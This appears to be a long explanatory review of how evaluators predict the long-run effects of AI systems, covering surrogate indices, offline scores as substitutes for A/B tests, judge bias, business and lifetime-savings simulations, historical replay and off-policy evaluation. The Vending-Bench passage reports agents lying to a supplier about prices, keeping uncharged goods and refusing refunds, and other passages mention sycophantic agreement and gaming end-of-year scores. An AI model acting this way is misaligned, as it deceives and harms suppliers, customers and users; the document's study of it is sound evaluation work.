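Many companies have plenty of user records but few long experiments, so they fit the index to records of ordinary use. Workshop participants expected this to produce biased estimates, for the same reason as in the free-time example. A 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora tested this directly. It varied the number of advertisements that listeners heard, and researchers compared the results with estimates from observational methods. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the observational estimates of long-term effects were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls. Effects after a year could also be more than double those after two months, so waiting a little longer would not have been enough.

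A biased index can still lead to good decisions. Participants from two organisations reported that effects on their observational indices were highly correlated with long-term effects in experiments. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from an index using one month of data were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study had little statistical power to compare decisions based on the index with decisions based on actual long-term results.

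Participants agreed that when a company has enough past experiments, it is better to learn from them. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) did this with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. The method treats each experiment as one observation. It predicts a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects on days 6 to 19, using past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path.

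Hartog and colleagues found that treatment effects changed over time in a different way from the outcomes (p = 0.00002). The two patterns should have matched if surrogacy and comparability held and the relationships were linear. Their method predicted day-55 effects more accurately than methods that forecast each group's average outcome and took the difference. They could not compare it with the original surrogate index, which needs data on individual users.

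Predicting late effects from early ones can go wrong when the effects are small. Suppose a change does nothing, but the treatment group happens to have slightly more heavy users. Both early and late use will then look higher in that group. Across many such experiments, early effects will seem to predict late ones even though no real effects exist. Hartog and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that each experiment is large enough for this noise not to matter. For smaller experiments, Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy that randomly splits each experiment's users into two halves and measures the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so they no longer create a false pattern.

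Other researchers have tried to improve the index without needing a large collection of experiments. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses additional variables, such as test scores from before a training programme, to correct for hidden causes such as ability. For the Job Corps programme, this method comes close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index is biased. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) shows that noisy early measurements shrink the estimated effect towards zero, and that using more of them reduces the problem. If each measurement is half signal and half noise, one recovers 50% of the effect and ten recover 91%.

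### Predicting the effects of AI advice

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they change a model or its instructions. But the evidence from platforms mostly concerns whether people keep using a service and how much they spend. Even if a week of return visits predicts six months of return visits, neither figure measures whether the advice helped anyone.

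An index can predict well-being only if somebody has measured well-being. A developer of a careers assistant, for example, could ask users after three months whether they had found work and after two years what they earned. The GAIN results suggest that this might work, since early employment and earnings predicted later employment and earnings. The effects of advice about retirement savings would be much harder to predict, because very little of the outcome shows in the first few months. An index also leaves out anyone whose outcomes aren't in the historical records.

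The overall rarity of reversals is also weak reassurance about advice, because platforms have seen effects reverse when content quality changed. An answer that reads well but turns out to be wrong is like a clickbait headline. Making a chatbot agree with users more often could improve satisfaction while harming their decisions, which a change to its layout is unlikely to do.

Comparability is also a problem because developers often replace their models. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues tested one assistant trained with hindsight and another trained on immediate feedback. The second served customers much worse, but an index fitted to early satisfaction with the first would have predicted nearly the same benefit from both.

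An early measurement can also become worse at predicting a late outcome once people try to increase the measurement itself. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement at seven days and at 60 days. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will open the app on day seven, but the app won't be any more useful. Similarly, a developer might find that people who act on health advice within a week tend to be healthier a year later. If the developer trained a model to increase the share of people who act within a week, the model could learn to recommend easy things, such as drinking a glass of water, and the link with health would weaken.

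Even a developer who uses an index only to choose between finished models, and never to train them, needs some long experiments to check whether the index still works. Participants thought a few could be enough to test an existing index, although building one from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has early measurements. The experiments also have to test changes similar to the ones the developer wants to judge. If an index correctly predicted the effects of new notifications, that would be little evidence that it could predict the effects of a model that gives different medical advice.

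## When an offline score can replace an experiment

The surrogate indices at Netflix and DoorDash shorten experiments, but some users still have to receive the new version before anyone can predict its effect. An offline score (an output score on a fixed set of test cases) is available before any user sees the new version. If changes in that score reliably predicted changes in users' outcomes, a company could release some updates without an experiment.

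Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when an offline score could justifiably replace an experiment. He analyzes changes to an AI system, such as a new prompt or a different model. Each change has an effect on the offline score and an effect on the online outcome. A large enough A/B test would measure the online effect.

### Four kinds of validity

People who call a score "valid" may mean any of four things:

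| Kind of validity | What evaluators compare | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | A judge's grades and people's grades of the same answers | Does the judge agree with people? |
| Cross-system | A benchmark's ranking of different models and people's ranking of them | Does the benchmark rank models as people do? |
| Unit-level | Each user's early measurement and later outcome in one experiment | Does the early measurement account for the treatment's whole effect? |
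| Trial-level | The effects of many changes on the score and on the outcome | Does a change in the score predict a change in the outcome? |

A company deciding whether to release an update needs trial-level validity, which statisticians call trial-level surrogacy. As with ImpactBench, agreement between a judge and human graders doesn't show that users are better off. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) makes this point about a streaming service that explained its recommendations to members. The judge's grades closely matched people's and showed few defects, but the company still ran a five-week A/B test to see whether the explanations helped. Sessions in which members found something to play rose by 0.3%, a small benefit that the judge's grades could not have distinguished from none.

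Cross-system validity is also too weak to justify replacing an experiment. The models in a benchmark ranking often differ greatly in ability, so a benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones may not help in choosing between two drafts of a prompt that differ only slightly.

Schultzberg proves that unit-level validity, though it seems closer to what the company needs, neither guarantees trial-level validity nor follows from it. Suppose two updates both make users more satisfied, one by explaining its advice better and the other by agreeing with them. The satisfied users then make better decisions after the first update and worse decisions after the second. Satisfaction could account for the whole effect in both experiments, yet the company could not infer from a rise in satisfaction whether the next update will help. Unit-level validity is also hard to test for an offline score,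 because the test cases are not users and have no later outcomes.

Testing trial-level validity requires a record of many past changes, including how each one affected both the offline score and the outcome measured in an experiment. With only one past change, nobody can tell whether the two effects are generally related or happened to coincide.

### Release, reject or run an experiment

Let X be the measured change in the offline score and τ the true effect on the online outcome. The company chooses the highest risk of error it will accept, α, and follows this rule:

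- Release the change if P(τ ≤ 0 | X) ≤ α.
- Reject the change if P(τ > 0 | X) ≤ α.
- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

The first probability is the chance that the change does not help users, given its score. The second is the chance that it does.

Schultzberg illustrates the rule with invented figures for an AI customer-support agent. The offline score is the percentage of sampled replies that a judge considers correct. The online outcome is the percentage of customers whose problem is solved without a transfer to a human or a repeat contact within seven days. On average, a change to the agent raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points. Across changes, the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points for the score and 0.3 points for the outcome. The effect on the score explains 60% of the variation in the effect on the outcome (a squared correlation of 0.6). Each measured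 score change has a standard error of 1 point.

If both effects follow a normal distribution, these figures give a prediction for any new change:

Expected online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (X − 0.5)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. With α at 10%, the rule works out as follows:

| Change in score | Expected online effect | Chance that the change does not help | Decision |
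|---|---|---|---|
| +5.00 | +0.47 | 2% | Release |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Release |
| +1.00 | +0.10 | 33% | Experiment |
| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% | Reject |

The company would release changes that score +2.94 or higher and reject those that score −3.02 or lower. It would then decide on about 20% of changes without an experiment, releasing 14% and rejecting 6%. An improvement of one point isn't enough for release, because a third of the changes with that score don't help users. About 5% of all released changes don't help, which is below the 10% limit because most released changes score above the +2.94 threshold.

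The saving depends heavily on how closely the two effects are related. The rule would settle about 3% of changes if the squared correlation were 0.3, and about 43% if it were 0.9. A more precise score also helps. Halving its standard error to 0.5 points lowers the release threshold to +2.36, while doubling it to 2 points raises the threshold to +5.18.

### Why the relationship looks weaker than it is

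To use the rule, the company has to estimate the relationship between offline and online effects from past experiments. It never observes the true effects, only noisy estimates of them, because the offline test set is finite and the A/B test has a limited number of users. Noise in either estimate makes the two effects look less closely related than they are.

The observed squared correlation is the true one multiplied by the reliability of each measurement, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between changes. In the example, the score effects have a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, so their reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the outcome effects, both variances are 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. The company would therefore observe:

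0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that didn't correct the 0.24 for noise would underestimate how good its score is. Every experiment reports a standard error, so the company can subtract the average noise variance from the observed variances and recalculate the correlation. Schultzberg tested this correction on simulated records of 200 changes, with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13 and the corrected ones averaged 0.53, though individual corrected estimates were still often off by about 0.17.

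The correction can also make a score look better than it is. Many companies run experiments only on changes that have already passed an offline check, so their records cover a narrow range of scores. Subtracting the usual amount of noise can then remove more variance than the records contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this makes a true squared correlation of 0.6 appear to be 1. A company that knows how the earlier check worked can adjust for its effect.

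Scoring the same conversations that supply the online outcome can also inflate the estimate, just as measuring early and late effects in the same users can. In a simulation where the errors in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate rose from 0.6 to 0.98, and 11.6% of released changes did not help, above the 10% limit.

### A judge that treats two systems differently

More test cases reduce random noise, but not a judge's bias. If an AI judge makes the same kinds of mistake equally often on the old and new versions, the mistakes shrink every score change by the same proportion, and the company can allow for that. If the mistakes are more common on one version, the worse version can score higher.

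Suppose 63% of the old version's answers are good and 65% of the new version's are. The judge accepts 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it dislikes their style:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are good | 63% | 65% |
| Good answers that the judge accepts | 90% | 87% |
| Bad answers that the judge accepts | 5% | 5% |
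| All answers that the judge accepts | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The new version is 2 points better, but the judge's figures show it as 0.25 points worse. The judge's ordinary mistakes shrink the gain to 1.7 points, and its lower acceptance rate for the new version's good answers then subtracts 1.95 points (0.03 × 65).

Adding test cases makes the wrong result more likely. In a similar example by Schultzberg, the true gain is 1.6 points and the judge has the same 3-point bias. With 1,000 test cases per version, the judge's scores show a loss 58% of the time. By the same calculation, this would rise to about 99% with 100,000 cases.

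Evaluators can detect the bias by having people label a sample of answers from both versions. If the labels show how often the judge is wrong on each version, the evaluators can correct the score. If they show only that the bias is at most 3 points, the apparent loss of 0.25 is compatible with anything from a true loss of 3.8 to a true gain of 3.2. The judge's overall rate of agreement with people isn't enough, because it can hide a difference between versions. Checking each version separately matters most when a company switches models, since AI judges can favour their own answers.

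### A precise score that did not predict clicks

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that used A/B tests to choose its headlines. After he removed tests with faulty randomisation and headlines that too few people had seen, 183 headline changes remained. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The online outcome was the share of people who clicked.

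Both measurements were fairly precise, with an estimated reliability of 0.93 for the score and 0.74 for clicks, so noise could not have hidden a strong relationship. Even after correcting for noise, the squared correlation between them was only 0.023. The release threshold was 134 points, which no change could reach on a 100-point scale, so the rule required an experiment for all 183 changes.

This result provides little evidence about whether better scores can predict outcomes. The judge rated how informative a headline was, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. A score designed to predict clicks might have done better. The test shows that measuring a score precisely doesn't make it relevant, and that the rule can detect a weak relationship and fall back on experiments. Schultzberg also sorted the changes into ten types, such as adding or removing a particular text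 feature, but each type had at most 27 changes, too few to show whether the score worked for some types.

A higher offline score can predict a gain in one outcome and a loss in another. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports a two-week experiment at the online shop OTTO with five versions of a recommendation system. Versions that included more of the relevant products in their top 20 recommendations got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks led to purchases. The measure's usefulness therefore depended on which outcome the shop wanted to improve.

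### Evidence from companies

Few companies publish both offline and online effects for many versions of an AI system, but *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) does so for the digital bank Nubank. The bank's agent answers questions about card deliveries, and the paper compares ten versions of it with a basic version. The two versions that improved most offline cut the average failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points, and customer satisfaction rose by 37 points. A version that barely improved offline had almost no effect on satisfaction.

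Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong and conclude that offline improvements reliably predict online ones. Ten versions are little evidence for that, especially since the team never learned whether customers would have liked the candidates it dropped for low offline scores. Later versions also had more tools, including one for reissuing cards, which customers may have valued for reasons the judges did not grade.

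Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the relationship differs between products:

| Agent | Fall in offline failures | Gain in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | About 20–25 points | 37 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points |
| Credit limits | 15.0 and 11.3 points on two criteria | 4.5 points |

The agents had different criteria and starting points, so their failure rates are not directly comparable. But predictions of satisfaction with the other two agents based on the card-delivery results would have been far off. Nubank asked customers how satisfied they were right after the conversation, so even these outcomes are early ratings.

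In a larger study from Meta, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) evaluated different kinds of change together. They trained a classifier to predict from an AI assistant's answer whether the user would come back within six hours. They used past experiments to build a formula that combines the classifier's score with three other features, including whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. They then kept the formula unchanged and compared its predictions with seven-day engagement in later experiments.

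The table covers 113 comparisons from eight of those experiments. F1 combines the share of an evaluator's predictions that were right with the share of real effects it found. A perfect score is 100%.

| Comparisons | F1, classifier alone | F1, combined formula |
|---|---|---|
| All 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| 78 within the same capability tier | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| 35 between tiers | 3.0% | 97.1% |

The classifier by itself predicted the wrong direction 31 times, always in comparisons between tiers, while the formula never did. In an earlier group of experiments, the classifier was also wrong in all 22 comparisons between tiers. A company that relied on it to choose between models of different capability would nearly always have chosen the one with lower engagement.

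Most of the formula's advantage came from information about the models' tiers. Within a tier, its 3.7-point lead could be chance, and 17 of its 42 predictions of an effect did not match a significant result. Meta mainly uses the formula to choose among prompts and training checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), which usually belong to the same tier. Li and colleagues recommend it only for deciding which candidates to test first, and they warn that engagement is not the same as user welfare.

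*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compared five offline benchmarks with A/B tests of 20 versions of a system that suggests code as programmers type, and found no reliable relationship between the two. None of the correlations it presents was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Scores on one benchmark correlated only weakly with how many suggestions programmers accepted (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.05 in the two phases of the project), but much more strongly with how many they dismissed (0.84 and 0.60). The benchmark may partly have measured how often a version made suggestions.

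The study was too small to show that the benchmarks can't predict outcomes. Each phase had at most ten experiments. With ten, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. In the support-agent example, noise reduces the observed correlation to √0.24 ≈ 0.49, so a study of this size would probably miss a relationship strong enough to be useful.

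### How the rule hides its own failures

Once a company starts using the release rule, it stops running experiments on the changes it releases or rejects by score alone, so it can't tell whether the rule still works for them. In the support-agent example, the company would run experiments only on changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94. If developers found ways to gain 5 points without helping customers, the company would release those changes without an experiment.

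Partway through Schultzberg's simulation of this problem, raising the true score by more than 2 points began to reduce the benefit to customers. The simulated company was releasing about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, and the share of these that did not help rose to 31%, about three times the limit. A statistical monitor of the remaining experiments detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs, because those experiments included few of the affected changes.

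The remedy is to audit the rule by running A/B tests on a random sample of the changes it would release, so that the audited changes represent all of them. In the example, they should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and a much lower figure would be a warning. When the simulated company audited 40% of its releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs. A company could also audit rejected changes this way to see whether it was discarding good ideas.

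Auditing 40% of releases lowers the share of changes that need no experiment from about 20% to 14%. But an audit need not delay a release, since most users can receive the new version while a small group stays on the old one. Auditing fewer releases would require fewer experiments but take longer to reveal a problem.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 10% limit holds only if the next change resembles the past ones. Schultzberg simulated two types of change, with squared correlations of 0.72 and 0.02. Combining them gave 0.27, which described neither type. When the combined rule was applied to the type with almost no relationship, 10.6% of the releases did not help, about twice the simulation's 5% limit. Companies therefore need to decide which changes belong together before they estimate the relationship. That leaves fewer past changes of each type, which makes a rule more likely to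 exceed its limit. In simulations with the same 5% limit, this happened with 20% of records of 100 changes and 6% of records of 400.

The calculations also assume that the effects follow a normal distribution. Some departures from this did little harm in the simulations. But when one change in five followed a weaker, undetected relationship, 26% of releases did not help, well above the 10% limit. Apart from the Upworthy test, Schultzberg, the paper's only author, relies on mathematics and simulation. He does not report a company using the rule to make real decisions.

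Even a rule that stays within its limit controls only how often a release fails to help, not how much damage a bad release does. For medical or financial advice, limiting expected harm would make more sense.

The rule also misses whatever the experiments behind it missed. If those experiments lasted seven days, it predicts seven-day outcomes. A rule based on month-long results, for example, could have supported dropping Facebook's restrictions on clickbait. To replace a longer trial, the company would need long-run outcomes for a few hundred comparable changes. Medicine has far less data than that on AI advice, and the two Penda studies together supply one pair of effects.

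## Simulating decisions and replaying past ones

Evaluators who can't wait for long-run outcomes can simulate them, test the system on past events, or reuse records of what happened after an earlier system's recommendations.

| Method | What evaluators need | What they do | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | A model of how the world responds to each action | Let the system make decisions over months or years of simulated time | The simulated result of all its decisions |
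| Historical replay | Records of what people knew at a past date and what happened later | Show the system only the earlier records and ask for a prediction or decision | A comparison with what really happened |
| Off-policy evaluation | Logs of an earlier system's recommendations and their outcomes | Give more weight to the recommendations the new system makes more often | An estimate of the new system's average outcome |

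### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, orders stock, moves it into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

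The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs. Unsold stock isn't counted, so an agent can raise its score by running down its stock in the last weeks. The score also leaves out anything that would happen in a second year, such as customers failing to return.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results as of September. GPT-6 Astra did best, ending the year with about $15,500 on average, followed by GPT-6 Sol with about $14,400. Grok 4.7 made about $10,500, and Claude Opus 5.5 about $9,200, roughly $2,000 less than the older Claude Opus 5.

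According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's balance.

Results vary a lot between runs. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181, so the $245 difference is weak evidence that Opus 5 is better. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) found that agents' performance often deteriorated over a long run, although each small task was easy. Andon Labs now reports no such decline among the best models.

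The balance doesn't show how an agent earned its money. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a false price that the supplier then matched. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests. In a real business, suppliers and customers would bear these costs. Agents don't need to be dishonest to score high, though, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied. Andon Labs could check for lies because the simulation keeps every email and note, which a real shop might not.

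### A simulation built from real sales

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger simulation built from six months of sales records from 99 real vending machines. One agent runs 20 machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and choosing from 1,372 products. Deliveries take about three days, stock can expire, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The score is the agent's cash plus the cost of its unexpired stock, so the agent gains nothing by running down stock at the end.

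Shi and colleagues ran five AI models three times each, and compared them with a simple program that estimates demand from the past 30 days and restocks every week:

| Agent | Average final assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Simple program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

Kimi K3's results had a standard deviation of 42,000 yuan, nearly half their average. In one run it ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, with 2,158 already in the warehouse. DeepSeek once paid 35 yuan to add four items to a machine it had visited the day before, although the machine had earned only about 5 yuan since.

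Grading individual decisions would have been misleading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and set the best prices for the stock it had, but its machines were empty on a quarter of days. GPT-6.1 Sol missed the most profit through its prices, yet it ended with three times as much money as Claude Sonnet 5.5. A shorter test would also have overstated growth, which was slower near the end than in the second month or so in 13 of the 15 runs.

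Shi and colleagues checked the simulated customers against eight weeks of real sales held out from the test version of the model. Simulated total sales were within 0.7% of the real total. But the errors in weekly sales for individual machines added up to 47% of sales, only moderately better than the 56% from assuming each machine would repeat its recent average.

This check says nothing about how customers respond to new prices, because the simulated machines kept to standard ones. Shi and colleagues chose the price response themselves. In their model, a product's appeal is proportional to:

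(price / standard price)^−ε

The elasticity, ε, is between 2.4 and 3.5, depending on the type of site. Suppose an agent raises the price of a snack from 10 to 11 yuan and pays 5 yuan for each one. If the snack is a small part of what the machine sells, the results are roughly:

| ε | Change in sales | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −13% | +4% |
| 2.4 | −20% | −5% |
| 3.5 | −28% | −14% |

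If the true elasticity were 1.5, an agent that learned from the simulation not to raise prices would have learned the wrong lesson.

### A lifetime of financial advice

Real savers would need decades to show whether financial advice had served them well. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated those decades. They first asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI system and to request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 89, repeating four steps for each year of life:

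1. Choose the prompts of a survey respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replace the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for advice of up to 200 words.
3. Have a smaller model turn the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. Draw the year's income, job changes and investment returns at random, then update the person's savings.

The yardstick is the plan that someone would follow if they knew the odds of each event and made the best use of their money. In simplified form, this plan maximises:

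E[Σₜ βᵗ cₜ^(1−γ) / (1−γ)]

cₜ is spending in year t, and the sum covers the years the person is alive. β is how much next year's well-being counts relative to this year's, and γ measures how much the person dislikes large swings in spending. If both years count equally, a person with γ = 2 is as well off spending $60,000 one year and $30,000 the next as spending $40,000 in each. With γ = 5.3, the equivalent steady amount is about $34,800 a year.

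The advice was good when judged by broad principles. Nearly everyone who followed it had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, whereas over 20% of respondents in every age group had less than that. It also led nearly everyone to own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and to hold a smaller fraction of their wealth in shares after about age 45.

The advice did less well after a job loss. Income fell by about half, and recommended spending fell by about as much, even when people had enough savings to live on. Under the ideal plan, spending barely fell. The results were similar when Choukhmane and colleagues added the person's full finances to the prompt, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

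The model's advice smoothed spending better when the researchers wrote the prompt. Their prompt gave the person's finances and assumptions about taxes and returns, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. Adding the finances to ordinary prompts had made little difference, so the instructions and assumptions probably helped more than the finances did.

Simulated savers' wealth also depended on who wrote the prompts. According to Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, savers who followed the answers to prompts by people who had not used AI for financial guidance had almost $100,000 (6%) less at age 60. The gap was roughly $50,000 (4%) for prompts by women or less financially literate people.

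To find out why advice differed by gender, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts. About two-thirds of the gap in the diversified shareholdings the model recommended came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the model's response to the label. A grader who read one year's answers might have missed these differences in advice, which add up over a lifetime.

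### How much depends on the economic model

Choukhmane and colleagues estimated which preferences would make GPT-5.2's advice ideal. The best fit for β, the weight on next year's well-being relative to this year's, was 1.034. At that rate, well-being at 65 would count nearly four times as much as well-being at 25. By this measure, the advice leads people to save too much. With the researchers' prompt, β fell to a more ordinary 0.99.

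Saving more may make sense for reasons the economic model leaves out. Choukhmane and colleagues mention that people might want to leave an inheritance, although few respondents said they did. They also suggest a high target may help people who usually save less than they are told to. The same questions apply to retirement, where over 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings a year, while withdrawals under the ideal plan were almost always higher.

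The simulation also has no borrowing, housing or insurance, so it cannot show the value of paying off a credit card, even though "debt" was one of the most prominent words in respondents' prompts. And it assumes that people follow the advice exactly, although participants in the South Korean pension experiment moved only about halfway towards a recommendation.

Choukhmane and colleagues found similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, so the findings hold for more than one AI model. They didn't test the economic assumptions this way, because they used the same ones each time. Conclusions that hold under many economic models, such as the value of emergency savings, are more reliable than an exact withdrawal rate. For this reason, they kept their comparison with people's actual behaviour qualitative.

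### Replaying the past

Historical replay uses real events, so evaluators don't have to invent the consequences. They choose a past date, hide everything that happened afterwards, and ask the system what will happen or what to do.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, applied this to judgements about scientific research. They gave 11 AI models evidence about papers and researchers up to January 2025, and blocked internet access. They asked the models to predict which of four new papers would get the most citations, which papers would win awards, and what professors would work on next. They then scored the answers against records from November 2025.

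When agents could take up to 50 steps to search the evidence, overall accuracy ranged from 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. With a limit of 15 steps, no model exceeded 28%. Part of the improvement probably came from agents having time to finish, since 29% of 1,759 reviewed runs ended before the agent gave an answer.

Searching raised accuracy by about 60 percentage points on questions about professors, but only about 10 on citations and even less on awards. A professor's next topic often follows from earlier papers, while a paper's reception is harder to infer from past records. An AI judge noted guessing in 43% of the runs that ended with a correct answer, so luck also played a part.

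### When the model already knows the answer

Replay is fair only if the system doesn't already know what happened. Hiding later documents isn't enough, because the model may have read about the events in training. This is called leakage. If a model can really forecast 55% of outcomes but remembers another 20% of them from training, its measured accuracy will be:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 64%

Ye and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing award predictions for papers from before and after the cutoff. If the models were relying on memory, they should have done better on the older papers. Instead, seven of the 11 did better on the newer ones, three did worse and one got none right in either group. This doesn't rule out leakage, because the two sets of papers may have differed in difficulty.

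The evidence given to the models can also include later information. For the citation questions, it included older papers' citation counts as of October 2025, nine months after the cutoff. Those counts could reveal which topics became popular during 2025. GPT-5.2's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so Ye and colleagues gave it a later cutoff of 1 September. But the conferences that supplied the new papers had taken place by then, so its training data may have included some of the papers or their awards.

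The surest protection against leakage is to use only events that happened after the model's training data ended, but this limits the period a replay can cover. If a model's data ended in June 2026, evaluators in October 2026 can test it on only about four months of events. To test its judgement about ten-year consequences, they would have to wait ten years or accept a risk of leakage. An older model would allow a longer test, but the result might not apply to the new one. *Proof of Time* measures citations within the year a paper appeared, which are weak evidence of its long-term influence.

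### Why a correct forecast is not yet a recommendation

As with the predictions of which students would drop out, a correct forecast doesn't show what a decision would change. A model may correctly predict that a famous laboratory's next paper will be widely cited, but the laboratory might publish the same paper without a foundation's money.

Historical records also show only the results of the option that someone chose. If a company kept its supplier and the supplier went bankrupt, a model that predicted the bankruptcy was right. But the records don't show how the company would have done with another supplier, which might have been slower or twice as expensive.

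Replay can score a recommendation directly when records show the result of every option and the decision is too small to change those results. For example, evaluators can replay a decision about how to invest $1,000 in shares, because they can look up the later price of every share and the purchase would hardly have affected it. They would still need to replay many different periods, because a system that always recommended technology shares would do well whenever those shares rose.

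### Reweighting logged decisions

Evaluators use off-policy evaluation to judge a new policy from records of what happened after an old policy made various recommendations. Each record needs to include the information available to the old policy, what it recommended, how likely it was to make that recommendation, and the outcome.

The basic method is importance sampling, which estimates the new policy's value as:

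V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢGᵢ

ρᵢ = Πₜ [π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)]

Here n is the number of records and Gᵢ is the outcome in record i. The terms π_new and π_old are the probabilities that each policy would make recommendation aₜ given the history hₜ so far. The symbol Π means the product of the ratios for all the decisions in a record.

For example, suppose a careers assistant told 200 users to take a course and 800 to apply for jobs, choosing at random. A year later, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second have work. A new policy would recommend the course 60% of the time. Each course record then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each of the others gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated employment rate under the new policy is:

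(200 × 3 × 0.7 + 800 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 62%

The evaluators get this estimate without giving the new advice to anyone. The method becomes much less precise when advice involves many decisions. Suppose the new policy always makes one particular recommendation at each step, and the old policy made the same one half the time:

| Decisions in a row | Share of records that match | Weight of each match | Expected matches in 100,000 records |
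|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 32 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 98 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.1 |

With ten decisions, only about 98 of the 100,000 records get a nonzero weight. If the new policy's true success rate is 60%, the standard error of the estimate is about 8 percentage points. Trying the new policy on 100,000 people would give a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points.

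Small changes in policy are easier to evaluate. If the old policy chose between two options equally often and the new one chooses the first 60% of the time, 100,000 old records of ten decisions each still provide roughly as much information as 68,000 records collected under the new policy. If each record contains 100 decisions, that number falls to about 2,000.

Statisticians have several ways to make the estimates more precise, but each has a cost or requires another assumption:

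| Remedy | How it works | Cost or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised weights | Divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records | Adds a bias that shrinks as the number of records grows |
| Capped weights | Limit how much any one record can count | Adds a bias if the capped records have unusual outcomes |
| Step-by-step weights | Weight each early result only by the decisions that came before it | Helps only if some results arrive along the way |
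| Outcome model | Use the logs to predict the results of the new policy's choices | The predictions must be right even for choices the old policy rarely made |
| Doubly robust estimation | Use the weights to correct the outcome model's errors | Either the weights or the outcome model must be right |
| Weights for situations | Weight each situation by how often each policy leads to it, instead of weighting whole histories | The description of a situation must include everything from the past that affects what happens next |

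In the ten-decision example, normalising the weights would reduce the standard error from 8 points to about 5. Weighting situations can help more, because evaluators can learn from parts of many people's histories even if nobody's whole history matches. But people's situations are hard to describe completely. If a careers assistant's logs leave out that a user has already been rejected five times, the estimate may be wrong.

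Weighting cannot recover the effect of a recommendation that the old policy never made. Evaluators also need to know why the old policy made each choice. For example, if doctors prescribed antibiotics to patients who looked more seriously ill but didn't record how the patients looked, the logs would make antibiotics seem less effective than they are.

Another difficulty is that a chatbot will almost never give two users exactly the same long answer. So evaluators have to group answers into types, such as "take an antibiotic" and "wait", and assume that differences within a type don't matter. This assumption may fail, because wording can affect whether people follow the advice.

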